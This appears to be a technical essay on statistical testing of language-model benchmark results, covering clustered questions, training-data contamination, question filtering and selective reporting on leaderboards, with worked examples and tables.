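The correlations are tiny, but each subject averages about 859 questions. In the three pairs with the lowest correlations in D, and in one with a correlation of 0.0004, the two models get nearly the same questions right and wrong. The four pairs with the largest correlations agree much less. Models of different origins are more likely to be strong in different subjects, so clustering matters most in the comparisons people find most interesting.

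An unresolved gap can still be significant, because the 80 percent target requires a test statistic of at least 2.8 and significance requires only 1.96. For the two pairs that changed, dividing each pair's statistic by the square root of the design effect lowers it considerably. For ranks 4 and 5, it falls from 14.6 to 2.6. The p-value is about 0.02 under a t-distribution that accounts for having only 14 subjects, so the gap is still significant. For ranks 5 and 6, the statistic falls from 4.0 to 1.6 and the p-value rises from 0.00006 to about 0.14, so the gap is no longer significant.

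Kotawala repeated the count with other definitions of a cluster.

| Clusters | Unresolved gaps |
|---|---|
| 14 random groups | 4 of 9 |
| 28 half-subjects | 5 of 9 |
| 14 subjects | 6 of 9 |
| 4 levels of difficulty | 9 of 9 |

Subjects are the most sensible of the four definitions. The random groups are a check that the method does not find correlation where there is none. The result for half-subjects follows from the formula and is not evidence of weaker clustering. Halving the size of each cluster halves (m − 1)r, which reduces the design effect for ranks 4 and 5 from 31.5 to about 16 and the questions needed to about 7,100. This calculation wrongly treats two halves of the law questions as independent, although they still share whatever makes one model better at law. There are only four difficulty groups, and Kotawala formed them from the ten models' own scores, so nobody could have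 sampled them as groups.

### Sampled subjects or fixed ones

There is a good objection to treating MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects as clusters. The designers chose the subjects, and a new version of the benchmark would probably have the same 14 with new questions. The cluster calculation assumes instead that the subjects are a random sample and that another version would have different ones. Statisticians call fixed groups strata. If the subjects are strata, a model's advantage in law is part of the gap being measured, not random variation.

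The objection matters a lot in practice. For ranks 4 and 5, a correlation of 0.036 means the true gap has a standard deviation of about 9 points across subjects. The table gives 95 percent intervals for the average gap under each assumption, calculated from Kotawala's counts and correlations.

| Pair | Observed gap | Same 14 subjects, new questions | New subjects and new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
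| Ranks 4 and 5 | 6.6 points | 5.7 to 7.5 | 1.2 to 12.0 |
| Ranks 5 and 6 | 1.9 points | 1.0 to 2.8 | −0.7 to 4.5 |

If the subjects are fixed, the ordinary sign test rejects a true null hypothesis slightly less often than its significance level allows, because each subject contributes a set number of questions and differences between subjects no longer add noise.

Kotawala's robustness checks can't settle which view is right. Dropping one subject at a time left five or six gaps unresolved, and so did 99.9 percent of 1,000 random resamples of the subjects. These checks show that the models' strengths really do vary by subject, which is true on either view. Resampling the subjects also takes for granted that they are a sample. (Even then, the gap between ranks 4 and 5 was unresolved in only 55 percent of resamples.)

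The answer depends on whether the claim extends beyond MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects. If we treat the subjects as fixed, the evidence that the fourth model is better than the fifth on MMLU-Pro's mixture of them is overwhelming. The evidence that it is better at academic questions in general is much weaker. I would therefore apply the rise from four to six only to claims that extend beyond the 14 subjects.

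One way to tell whether groups of questions are fixed or are clusters is to ask whether a new version of the benchmark would keep them. A new version of DROP would replace its 588 passages, which are not of interest in themselves, so the passages are clusters. A new version of MGSM would keep the ten languages but replace the 250 problems, so the languages are fixed and the problems are clusters. Fixed subjects can also contain smaller clusters, such as several questions built from one template, and neither column of the table accounts for these.

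### Words from the same sentences

*MameLoshnLM* applies the exact McNemar test to single words, treating each as an independent item. The Yiddish model and Llama 3.1 8B each converted the words of 929 sentences to their dictionary forms, and the paper tested several grammatical categories separately. The words in a sentence come from a single model output, so a model that departs from the format may get several of them wrong together.

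Dividing McNemar's chi-square statistic by 3.84, its cutoff at the 5 percent level, gives the design effect at which each result would stop being significant.

| Category | Words | Wins for the Yiddish model and Llama | Design effect needed to undo the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participles with *ge-* | 236 | 110 to 2 | 27 |
| Verb conjugation | 1,084 | 196 to 56 | 20 |
| Forms of "to be" | 460 | 63 to 12 | 9 |
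| Adjective endings | 173 | 42 to 3 | 9 |
| Forms of "the" | 291 | 55 to 18 | 5 |
| Hebrew-origin plurals | 53 | 12 to 0 | 3 |

Participles that share a sentence are unlikely to have an effect this large. There is about one participle for every four sentences, so few sentences can contain several, and the design effect would be small even if results within each sentence were perfectly correlated.

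Repeated words are a bigger concern. A model that can convert a certain plural once will probably convert it every time, so the 12 wins on plurals may come from fewer than 12 nouns. If they came from five nouns or fewer, a test that counted each noun once could not reach significance. For "the", all 291 words are one of three forms, but Yiddish has no other forms that a new version of the benchmark could sample, so the result stands as a claim about those three.

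The same paper avoids most of the problem in its translation test by counting each sentence once, according to whether the translation contained a Hebrew-origin word that was also in the reference. The Yiddish model won 1,181 sentences and Llama won 47. Sentences from the same article are still related, but no plausible amount of clustering could explain that split.

### The same question counted three times

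A more extreme kind of cluster probably affects one result in the study of cheaper model versions by Kübler and colleagues. Their largest benchmark suite lists 1,192 items from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPQA comes in three nested sets. The extended set has 546 questions, the main set is 448 of those, and the diamond set is 198 of the main set. Since

198 + 448 + 546 = 1,192

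the suite almost certainly includes all three sets. If so, there are only 546 different questions. The suite asks 198 of them three times, 250 twice and 98 once. The paper gives only the combined total for GPQA, so this rests on the sizes matching exactly.

Copies of a question should usually get the same result. When Kübler and colleagues ran the original model twice with the same command, none of the 1,192 scores changed. Copies could still differ if the software put the answer options in a different order each time.

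The overlap matters for w8a16, a version of Llama-3.1 8B with 8-bit weights. Over all six benchmarks, it had 577 losses and 549 gains, for a pooled one-sided p-value of 0.21. But on GPQA it had 17 losses and 4 gains, which gives p = 0.0036. This is why the other two tests, based on the largest drop and on combining the separate p-values, gave p-values of 0.0136 and 0.0133. Either p-value is enough for the authors' rule to flag w8a16 as significantly worse.

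The suite asks each question 2.2 times on average, so if copies always flip together, the 21 flips come from about ten different questions. A typical split would then be eight losses to two gains instead of 17 to 4, which changes the results considerably.

| Test for w8a16 | As published | With each GPQA question counted once (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA alone | 0.0036 | 0.055 |
| Pooled | 0.21 | about 0.2 |
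| Largest drop | 0.0136 | 0.15 |
| Combined p-values | 0.0133 | 0.07 |

None of the three tests would then flag the model. The published result may therefore depend on counting some questions two or three times. This doesn't prove that it is a false alarm, because the split could be less favourable to w8a16 than 8 to 2, and copies that only sometimes flip together would give p-values between the two columns. The extended set contains every question, so using it alone avoids the problem. The paper's main finding, that 8-bit working memory made the model worse, is unaffected. That version had 25 losses and 25 gains on GPQA.

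### Testing whole clusters

The most direct remedy is to flip signs by cluster. The test adds up D within each cluster, then compares the overall total with the totals obtained by reversing the signs of different combinations of clusters. All the differences in a cluster change sign together, so it does not matter how strongly they are correlated, but the clusters must be independent of one another.

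Suppose two models answer ten questions on each of eight passages and disagree on 30 of the 80 questions.

| Passage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| B wins | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Total of D | +6 | +5 | +4 | +3 | +3 | +2 | −1 | −2 | +20 |

There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign signs to the eight totals. In eight of these assignments, the negative totals add up to 3 or less in absolute value, as they do in the data. The two-sided p-value is therefore 16/256 = 0.063, while the ordinary sign test on 25 wins and five losses gives 0.0003. The correlation within passages is only about 0.15.

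When the test treats each cluster of related questions as one observation, a significant two-sided result at the 5 percent level requires at least six clusters, just as a test on individual questions requires at least six discordant pairs. With exactly six clusters, all must favour the same model. Adding questions to the clusters does not lower the minimum number of clusters.

A test that flips the signs of whole clusters is exact if swapping the models' names throughout a cluster would leave the probabilities of the results unchanged. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Even when each item is scored right or wrong, a cluster total can take many values, so like a graded score it can average zero without being symmetric. If the models are merely equally accurate, the test is only approximately valid, and only with a good number of clusters.

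To get an exact test of equal accuracy, a researcher can pick one question at random from each cluster and run the ordinary McNemar test on those questions. This works for any correlation within clusters, as long as the clusters are independent draws and are either equal in size or meant to count equally. However, it discards most of the data, and the result depends on which questions are picked.

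Miller's clustered standard error is another option. It subtracts the average difference from each D, adds up the results within each cluster, squares these sums, and adds the squares. The standard error is the square root of that total divided by the number of items:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over clusters of (Σ within cluster of (D − D̄))² )

In the passage example, the standard error is √54/80 = 0.092, so the average gap of 0.25 is 2.7 standard errors from zero. The formula suits benchmarks with hundreds of clusters, such as DROP. With only a few clusters, the standard error it gives tends to be too small. Bowyer and colleagues also found that normal-approximation intervals work badly on small clustered benchmarks. The usual correction multiplies the standard error by √(C/(C − 1)) and uses a t-distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom.

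Statisticians have also adapted the McNemar and signed-rank tests. In 2003, Valerie Durkalski and colleagues published a version of McNemar's test for clustered pairs. When all clusters are the same size, the test squares the overall total of D, divides that by the sum of the squared cluster totals, and compares the result with the chi-square distribution. Here the result is 20²/104 = 3.85, just above the cutoff of 3.84.

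| Analysis of the eight passages | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Sign test, ignoring passages | 0.0003 |
| Clustered standard error, normal curve | 0.007 |
| Clustered standard error, corrected for eight clusters | 0.038 |
| Clustered McNemar test, chi-square | 0.0499 |
| Flipping whole passages | 0.063 |

The last two use the same statistic and differ only because eight clusters are too few for the chi-square curve to be accurate.

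For graded scores, Bernard Rosner, Robert Glynn and Mei-Ling Lee published a clustered signed-rank test in 2006. It ranks the sizes of all the differences together, as the ordinary test does, then adds up the signed ranks within each cluster and bases the variance on those sums. Somnath Datta and Glen Satten pointed out in 2008 that such tests can give wrong results when the size of a cluster is related to the differences within it. Suppose long passages have more questions and A is better at long passages. The two models could be equally good on a question from a randomly chosen passage while A wins more questions overall. Datta and Satten's test in effect draws one difference at random from each cluster and averages over all possible draws, so every cluster counts equally. Both tests still require symmetry.

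Whether passages or questions should count equally depends on what the score is for. A leaderboard that reports the share of questions answered correctly gives more weight to passages with more questions, and a test that flips the signs of the cluster totals uses the same weighting. Dividing each total by the number of questions in its cluster first would test the average over passages instead.

If two kinds of cluster overlap, as sentences and repeated words do in the Yiddish data, flipping signs together within one kind does not account for the dependence within the other. When one kind is nested inside another, such as questions within passages within books, flipping signs together within the largest groups accounts for both, but leaves fewer groups to flip.

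No test can recover the information lost to clustering, but a benchmark's designers can reduce the loss by spreading the questions over more passages. If D has a correlation of 0.2 within passages, 1,000 questions on 100 passages carry about as much information as 357 independent questions. With 500 passages, they carry about as much as 833.

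## Benchmark questions seen in training

Developers train language models on text from the web, where most benchmarks are published, so a model may have seen the questions and even the answers before being tested. This is called contamination, and it doesn't invalidate the calculations in the sign test or the signed-rank test. If model A has seen some of the questions and model B has not, A does score higher on them, and a significant result is correct about those questions.

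Two models with equal ability, meaning the same solve rate on similar questions that neither has seen, may not have equal chances of winning a benchmark item. If model A saw the answers in training, it can win most of the disagreements without being more able. Drawing the items at random doesn't help, because A's score on questions it has already seen doesn't measure its ability, however well they were sampled.

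### A tenth of the questions leaked to one model

Suppose models A and B each solve 60 percent of the questions they have not seen in training, and they answer independently. A tenth of the questions leaked into A's training data, and A solves 95 percent of those.

| Items | Share of benchmark | Only A right | Only B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen by neither model | 90% | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |
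| Seen by A | 10% | 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38 | 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 |
| All | 100% | 0.254 | 0.219 |

A's accuracy is 63.5 percent and B's is 60. On 1,000 items, A wins 254 to 219 on average, a lead of 35 with a standard deviation of about 22. By the normal approximation, A comes out significantly better in a two-sided sign test at the 5 percent level about 36 percent of the time. This rises to 95 percent with 5,000 items and over 99 percent with 10,000. Without the leak, it would be 2.5 percent at any size. More data makes the wrong conclusion more likely because the leak widens the expected gap between the models, and adding items reduces only the noise around that gap.

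The example treats all unseen questions as equally hard. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, so they disagree less often. Pairing then removes noise that might otherwise have hidden the leak's effect, which makes the same 3.5-point advantage easier to detect. Under Wang's rule that the variance of D is roughly p(1 − p), the test would favour A about 62 percent of the time with 1,000 items.

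If a share f of the items leaks and A's solve rate on them rises from s to t, the leak adds f(t − s) to the gap. A 2-point lead between models that solve 60 percent of new questions could therefore come from A having seen about 6 percent of the benchmark. On a small benchmark, one leaked question can be enough to change the test's result. The earlier split of 15 wins to five, for example, would no longer be significant if A had won one of those 15 questions only because it had seen the answer. Leaked items often share a source, such as one website, so they are also a kind of cluster.

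### When both models have seen the questions

If both models solve 95 percent of the leaked items, each is still equally likely to be the only one to solve a given item, so the false-positive rate does not rise. But the models tie on most of the leaked items, which reduces the test's power. Suppose A solves 65 percent of unseen questions and B solves 60 percent. With 1,000 unseen questions, the test detects the difference about 64 percent of the time. If both models have seen half the questions, that falls to about 32 percent.

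Leaked questions bias the comparison unless both models memorise them equally well. If a tenth of the questions leaked, and A solves 95 percent of those while B solves 80 percent, A will come out significantly better in about 35 percent of tests with 5,000 questions, even though the two models are equally good at new questions.

Larger models usually memorise more. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted benchmark questions a set number of times into the training text of models of several sizes. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount recommended by the Chinchilla rule. The table shows the accuracy of their smallest and largest models, in percent.

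| Copies of each question in training | 124 million parameters | 1.6 billion parameters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.22 | 52.06 | 9.84 |
| 4 | 48.14 | 67.61 | 19.47 |
| 12 | 56.92 | 82.32 | 25.40 |
| 32 | 80.70 | 91.85 | 11.15 |
| 144 | 96.45 | 95.40 | −1.05 |

Both models saw the questions equally often in every row. Four copies doubled the gap between them, and 144 copies erased it.

### New questions and deliberate leaks

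The best-known measurement used GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, with similar numbers of steps and answers of similar size. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k, while the strongest models of the time scored about the same on both sets.

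*Excess Separability* (2026) notes that such a gap could also arise if the new problems are harder in a way that wasn't controlled for. In a small direct check, fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, with standard deviations of about one problem, so a 10 percent difference in difficulty could have gone unnoticed. The differences between models are better evidence against this explanation, because models with similar GSM8K scores had different gaps, and harder problems should have lowered all of their scores.

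Leaked questions are probably not the only cause of inflated scores. Zhang and colleagues found that one of the models with the most inflated scores assigned a fairly low probability to the text of GSM8K, and they suspect that information about the solutions reached it through a later stage of training. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data but showed almost no inflation.

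*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) changed the numbers in GSM8K problems and counted logical errors. The error rate rose by 6 points for Gemma 2 2B, 4 for Mistral 7B and about 1 for GPT-4o. It fell by 2 points for Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3 Mini, and a leak of the original questions can't explain a fall. Differences of a point or two in such comparisons may therefore be noise.

Contaminating a model on purpose avoids the matching problem. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models, of up to 344 million parameters, on text containing the MATH test problems. Up to ten copies of the problems hardly changed the scores, and about 100 copies raised them close to the maximum. The gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. It also shrank at higher sampling temperatures,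 because one wrongly chosen word can stop a model from reproducing a memorised solution. Some heavily contaminated models were one-fortieth as accurate at a temperature of 1 as at 0.

In *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026), the gain persisted after the questions were rewritten. Singh created 2,048 multiple-choice programming tasks in which the right choice depended on an invented fact. He trained one copy of a model on the facts for half the tasks and another copy on the facts for the other half, so each task was answered by one copy that had seen its fact and one that had not. Across two models and two kinds of task, seeing the fact in training raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points. The gain was 3.2 to 10.3 points when the tasks were reworded and 2.8 to 5.6 points when their structure was changed. The two studies probably differ because Schaeffer's models had to reproduce whole solutions word by word,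 while Singh's needed only one fact, which was just as useful in the rewritten task.

### The case that leaks matter little

Bordt and colleagues also found that models forget. A small model trained on questions 144 times early in training had no remaining advantage on them after training on more than five times the Chinchilla amount, and developers train most modern models well beyond that. When the researchers trained OLMo-7B, an open model, on each question four times partway through training, its accuracy on them rose by 17 points. After another 13 percent of the remaining training, the gain had fallen to about 2 points. This is good evidence that a few early copies do little harm. It doesn't show the same for questions that appear late in training or keep recurring, and contamination had the strongest effect when questions recurred throughout training.

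In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) ranked 47 public models on 3,691 questions from four benchmarks, then ranked them again on reworded versions. The correlation between the rankings was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Only three of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed an advantage on the original questions that two methods could detect. As a check, Xiao and Cheng added deliberately contaminated models to the GSM8K ranking, and one of them fell 17 places on the reworded questions.

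This is strong evidence that contamination did not reorder the whole ranking. It is weaker evidence about a test between two particular models, because the 47 models differ so widely in ability that the correlation would be high even if many neighbours in the ranking swapped places. The smallest advantage the method could reliably detect was 3.4 to 5.0 points, depending on the benchmark. The leak in the example above added 3.5 points, which would have been below that limit on three of the four benchmarks. About one case in 20 showed an advantage of 3.5 points or more, though some of those will be due to chance. The method also measures each public model against the others, so it can't detect inflation that all of them share.

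### SWE-bench Verified

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified and their solutions come from public code repositories. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an attempt to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce memorised details. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or specific parts of the task description. This proves that the models had seen material from those tasks in training, but it doesn't measure how much this raised their scores.

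The same audit suggests why the effect could be large. Of 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model often failed, 59.4 percent had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. Some of the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. A model that remembers the name can pass such a test, while an equally good programmer who has never seen the fix will probably fail. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too.

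Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure how many points a model gains from having seen benchmark questions in training. They renamed files and functions, reordered and rewrote parts of the code, and reworded the problem descriptions, but kept each program's behaviour and bug the same.

| Model | Original tasks | Rewritten tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
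| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 points |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 points |

The Gemini model's drop is not comparable with the others, because the model attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of a leak. GPT-5.4-mini leads GPT 5.1 by 2.2 points on the original tasks and trails by 0.6 on the rewritten ones, though neither difference is much more than one standard error.

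Chen and colleagues applied the rewriting to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release to check that it had not simply made the tasks harder. The model solved 19 of them (17.27 percent) in each form. The check is weak because it covers one model and few successes. If rewriting had reduced the model's successes by the same fraction as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved only four or five fewer tasks, and variation between runs could hide that difference.

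Contamination may not explain all of the drop. Most of it came from the renaming, which also makes it harder to use general knowledge of a popular library such as Django. A user may want the benchmark to reward that knowledge, since it is useful for programming with Django. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites other researchers' finding that models recalled file paths up to 76 percent of the time for SWE-bench tasks and up to 53 percent for tasks from outside the benchmark. Much of what looks like memory of the benchmark may be familiarity with public code in general.

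Using only questions written after a model's training data ends is a cleaner approach, but the model may still have seen some of the material. *BenchChecker* (2026) looked for signs of memorisation in 580 code repositories created at the end of 2023, after the reported cutoffs of the three models it tested. It flagged 68 to 82 repositories per model at the 5 percent level. Chance alone would produce about 29, so the excess is 7 to 9 percent of the repositories. It may arise because new repositories can contain old code.

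### Comparing originals with rewrites

If a clean rewrite of every question is available, the simplest remedy is to run the McNemar test on the rewrites alone. To find out whether leaks inflated the gap on the original questions, a researcher can compare how much each model loses when the question changes. For each item, compute

E = (A's original score − A's rewrite score) − (B's original score − B's rewrite score)

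For example, if A solves only the original and B solves both versions, E is 1 − 0 = 1. Equivalently, E is the paired difference D on the original minus D on the rewrite. An average above zero suggests that A gained more than B from the original wording. For GPT-5.4-mini and GPT 5.1, the average is 11.2 − 8.4 = 2.8 points, which is probably within chance variation for 500 tasks.

E has sign symmetry if the items are independent and, when nothing has leaked, swapping an item's two versions would not change the probabilities of the results. Any pair of values of D is then equally likely in either order, so E is as likely to be +x as −x. The rewritten version of each item must therefore meet several requirements.

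- It has to be as hard as the original for each model. Making it equally harder for both is not enough. Suppose the new wording cuts the odds of a right answer by 40 percent. A model that solved 90 percent of the originals drops by about 6 points and one that solved 60 percent drops by about 13, so the weaker model looks contaminated. The problem is real: Xiao and Cheng found that rewording HellaSwag lowered the scores of clean models by about 21 points.
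- Neither of the two models should write the rewrites, because a model probably finds its own questions easier.
- Neither model may have seen the rewrites. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that training on reworded test questions raised models' scores to the level of GPT-4 on three benchmarks.
- Each item needs its own rewrite. If a program makes the same change throughout and one model handles that change badly, the values of E will move together.

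A benchmark's designers could meet the first requirement by writing two versions of every question, tossing a coin to decide which to publish, and keeping the other private. If publication has no effect on the gap between the models, the coin alone decides the sign of E, even if one version is harder. This applies Fisher's randomised experiment to leaked questions, and it doesn't require the questions to be a random sample.

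Without the coin, it's usually safer to assume only that E averages zero when neither model has an advantage. E can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 even for right-or-wrong scores, so the sign-flip test of the average is then the better choice, as it is for graded scores.

The comparison has low power because E contains the noise from two sets of answers. With 1,000 items, the leak in the first example makes the ordinary sign test give a misleading result 36 percent of the time, but the test on E detects the leak only about 20 percent of the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take roughly 6,100 items with one answer to each version, or about 670 items with ten. A nonsignificant result therefore does not rule out a leak. If the gain from the leak carries over to the rewritten questions, as it did in Singh's experiment, E can average close to zero even when the leak is large.

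Another option is to remove questions that a model may have seen in training. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic's headline scores for Claude Opus 4.7 excluded SWE-bench problems that showed signs of memorisation. When comparing two models, researchers have to remove the same questions for both, and choosing those questions based on one model's answers can itself bias the result.

### Detecting contamination from performance

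Outsiders rarely have access to a model's training data, so some methods look for signs of contamination in its answers. *PaCoST* (2024) uses a paired test to compare one model's confidence in its answers to original and reworded questions. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) uses accuracy and defines contamination by its effect, so a model counts as contaminated if it does better on a benchmark than its score on a similar reference benchmark predicts.

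ConStat predicts a model's score on the original benchmark from its score on a reference benchmark, using a smooth curve fitted to the scores of about 20 reference models on both. The curve allows the difference in difficulty between the benchmarks to vary with ability. In the paper's example, a model scores 60 percent on the reference benchmark, so the curve predicts 37 percent on the original. It actually scores 72 percent, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. The p-value comes from a bootstrap that resamples both the questions and the reference models.

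In tests on models that the researchers had deliberately contaminated, ConStat detected 89 percent of cases using reworded questions and 98 percent using newly generated ones. Among well-known models, it estimated that scores were inflated by about 8 points for Mistral 7B on GSM8K and for Llama 3 70B on the science benchmark ARC.

ConStat's estimates depend heavily on the reference benchmark. With MathQA as the reference, it estimated that Phi-2's GSM8K score was inflated by 39 points. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that this reflects a difference in format, since models could write out their reasoning on GSM8K but not on MathQA as they ran it. ConStat also measures inflation relative to the reference models, so if those models were trained on the benchmark too, it will underestimate the total inflation. Its bootstrap is approximate, so the p-value lacks the guarantee of an exact test.

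A significant ConStat result for A but not for B does not show that A gained more. To compare the two models, the researcher needs to estimate the difference between their inflations and the standard error of that difference. Resampling the same questions and reference models for both would provide the standard error.

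## Questions, models and sample sizes chosen after seeing results

The exact tests guarantee their false-positive rate for a single comparison, fixed in advance, on questions chosen without looking at either model's answers. If results influence which questions to keep, which models to compare or when to stop testing, the p-value can be badly wrong even when it is calculated correctly.

### Questions chosen because a model failed them

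Benchmark designers often keep only the questions that current models get wrong, since questions that every model can answer don't separate them. This puts the models used for filtering at a disadvantage. Suppose the solve rates of models A and B are independent of each other and spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a pool of questions, so both average 1/2. A answers each question once, and the designer keeps the ones it fails. A question with solve rate s survives with probability 1 − s, so A's average solve rate on the surviving questions is

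∫ s(1 − s) ds / ∫ (1 − s) ds = (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3

B's average on the remaining questions is still 1/2. Running A again on them raises its score from zero to 1/3 but does not remove the bias. In the new runs, only B is right on 1/3 of the questions and only A on 1/6, so B wins two thirds of the disagreements. With 200 questions, B is significantly better in the exact test about 90 percent of the time, although the models are equally good on the original pool.

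The bias is smaller when the models find the same questions hard. If both have average accuracy p over the pool, and their solve rates have variance V and correlation r, filtering on A's failures gives B a lead of

V(1 − r) / (1 − p)

This is 17 points in the example, where r is 0, and would be 3 points if r were 0.8. Filtering with a third model can also bias the comparison against whichever of A and B is more similar to that model.

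Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used such a filter to build *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. They tested each proposed question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image. A question with a short exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if at most one model got it right. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human experts to review.

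| Model | Used in the filter | Accuracy on the finished benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6% |
| o1 | yes | 8.0% |

Phan and colleagues attribute the scores above zero to noise in the models' answers, and warn against reading much into small changes near zero. We can't tell from the table how large the filter's effect is, because the models also differ in ability. Grok 2, for example, scored below three of the filter models despite its advantage. Still, comparing GPT-4o and Grok 2 on these questions would not be a fair test of which knows more. Later models don't have the direct handicap, but one that shares many weaknesses with the filter models may still score slightly lower.

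ANLI, a test of logical inference, has a similar history, since people wrote its items to fool particular models. Some filters are harmless. For example, dropping every question both models answered correctly doesn't change the McNemar result, because it removes only ties.

### The best of several variants

Developers usually finish training with several candidate versions of a model. If a developer tests ten of them against a rival, each with a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, and none is really better, the chance of at least one significant win is

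1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

if the ten results are independent. In practice they share the rival's answers, which makes them rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.5 between the ten average differences, the chance is about 25 percent, still five times the stated level.

The remedy is to choose the variant first and then test it on new questions. Rerunning it on the old questions removes the effect of lucky answers in the first run, but the variant may still score higher because it happens to suit those questions.

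The best-documented case of this kind of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could test many private model variants there and publish the score of only one. They counted ten private variants from Google and 27 from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, or 43 from Meta including a separate leaderboard for images. The paper discloses that several of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

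Two identical copies of one model, submitted to measure the effect of noise alone, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

Arena replied that the identical copies' error bars overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but picking the higher score exploits this noise. The dispute is about how much that choice adds to the score. Singh and colleagues give two figures from simulations: a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in a summary, and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out Arena's objections, points out that the simulation took the highest of several draws from a normal distribution, so the result depended on the spread Singh and colleagues had assumed. Arena's own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests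 and 3,000 votes.

A rough calculation gives a figure close to Arena's for identical models. On Arena's scale, 400 points correspond to ten-to-one odds, so a score based on n votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 347/√n points. The highest score among several identical variants is then too high by the following amounts on average.

| Identical variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
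|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Real variants differ in quality, so choosing among them can raise the score by more than this, but part of the increase comes from choosing a better model. Arena makes this point in its defence, and adds that its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any provider may test several variants. The software developer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first response did not address the main issue, that companies could hide the scores of the variants they rejected.

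Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still allows several private variants, but if a model was tested before release, its score is marked as preliminary until it receives enough votes after release. This is a sound remedy for lucky scores because the new votes played no part in choosing which variant to release. But if the old votes stay in the average, they still bias the score. With 3,000 lucky votes and 3,000 new ones, half of the original bias would remain.

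Fresh votes also don't help if the public gets a different model from the one voters judged. In April 2025, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Llama 4 Maverick it submitted was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### Many pairs of models

A leaderboard of ten models allows 45 pairwise comparisons, and the chance of at least one false positive grows with the number of pairs. The simplest correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5 percent significance level equally among the comparisons. Sture Holm published a better one in 1979. It orders the k p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/k, the second with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold.

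Holm's method limits the chance of even one false positive to 5 percent, however the comparisons are related. If t of the k null hypotheses are true, the method can reject at most k − t false ones before it first rejects a true one, so the threshold at that point is at most 0.05/t. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the t true hypotheses to have a p-value of 0.05/t or less, and the chance of that is at most t × 0.05/t = 0.05.

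Kotawala's exact p-values for the nine pairs of neighbouring models in MMLU-Pro's top ten show the difference between the two corrections. The three smallest are far below every threshold used in either correction.

| Order | Pair (ranks) | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 7 and 8 | 0.000007 | 0.0056 | 0.0083 |
| 5th | 5 and 6 | 0.00006 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 |
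| 6th | 8 and 9 | 0.0078 | 0.0056 | 0.0125 |
| 7th | 3 and 4 | 0.126 | 0.0056 | 0.0167 |

Six gaps are significant under Holm's correction and five under Bonferroni's, but both calculations correct for only nine comparisons. The scores determined which models were neighbours in the ranking, so strictly limiting the chance of any false positive requires correcting for all 45 pairs of models.

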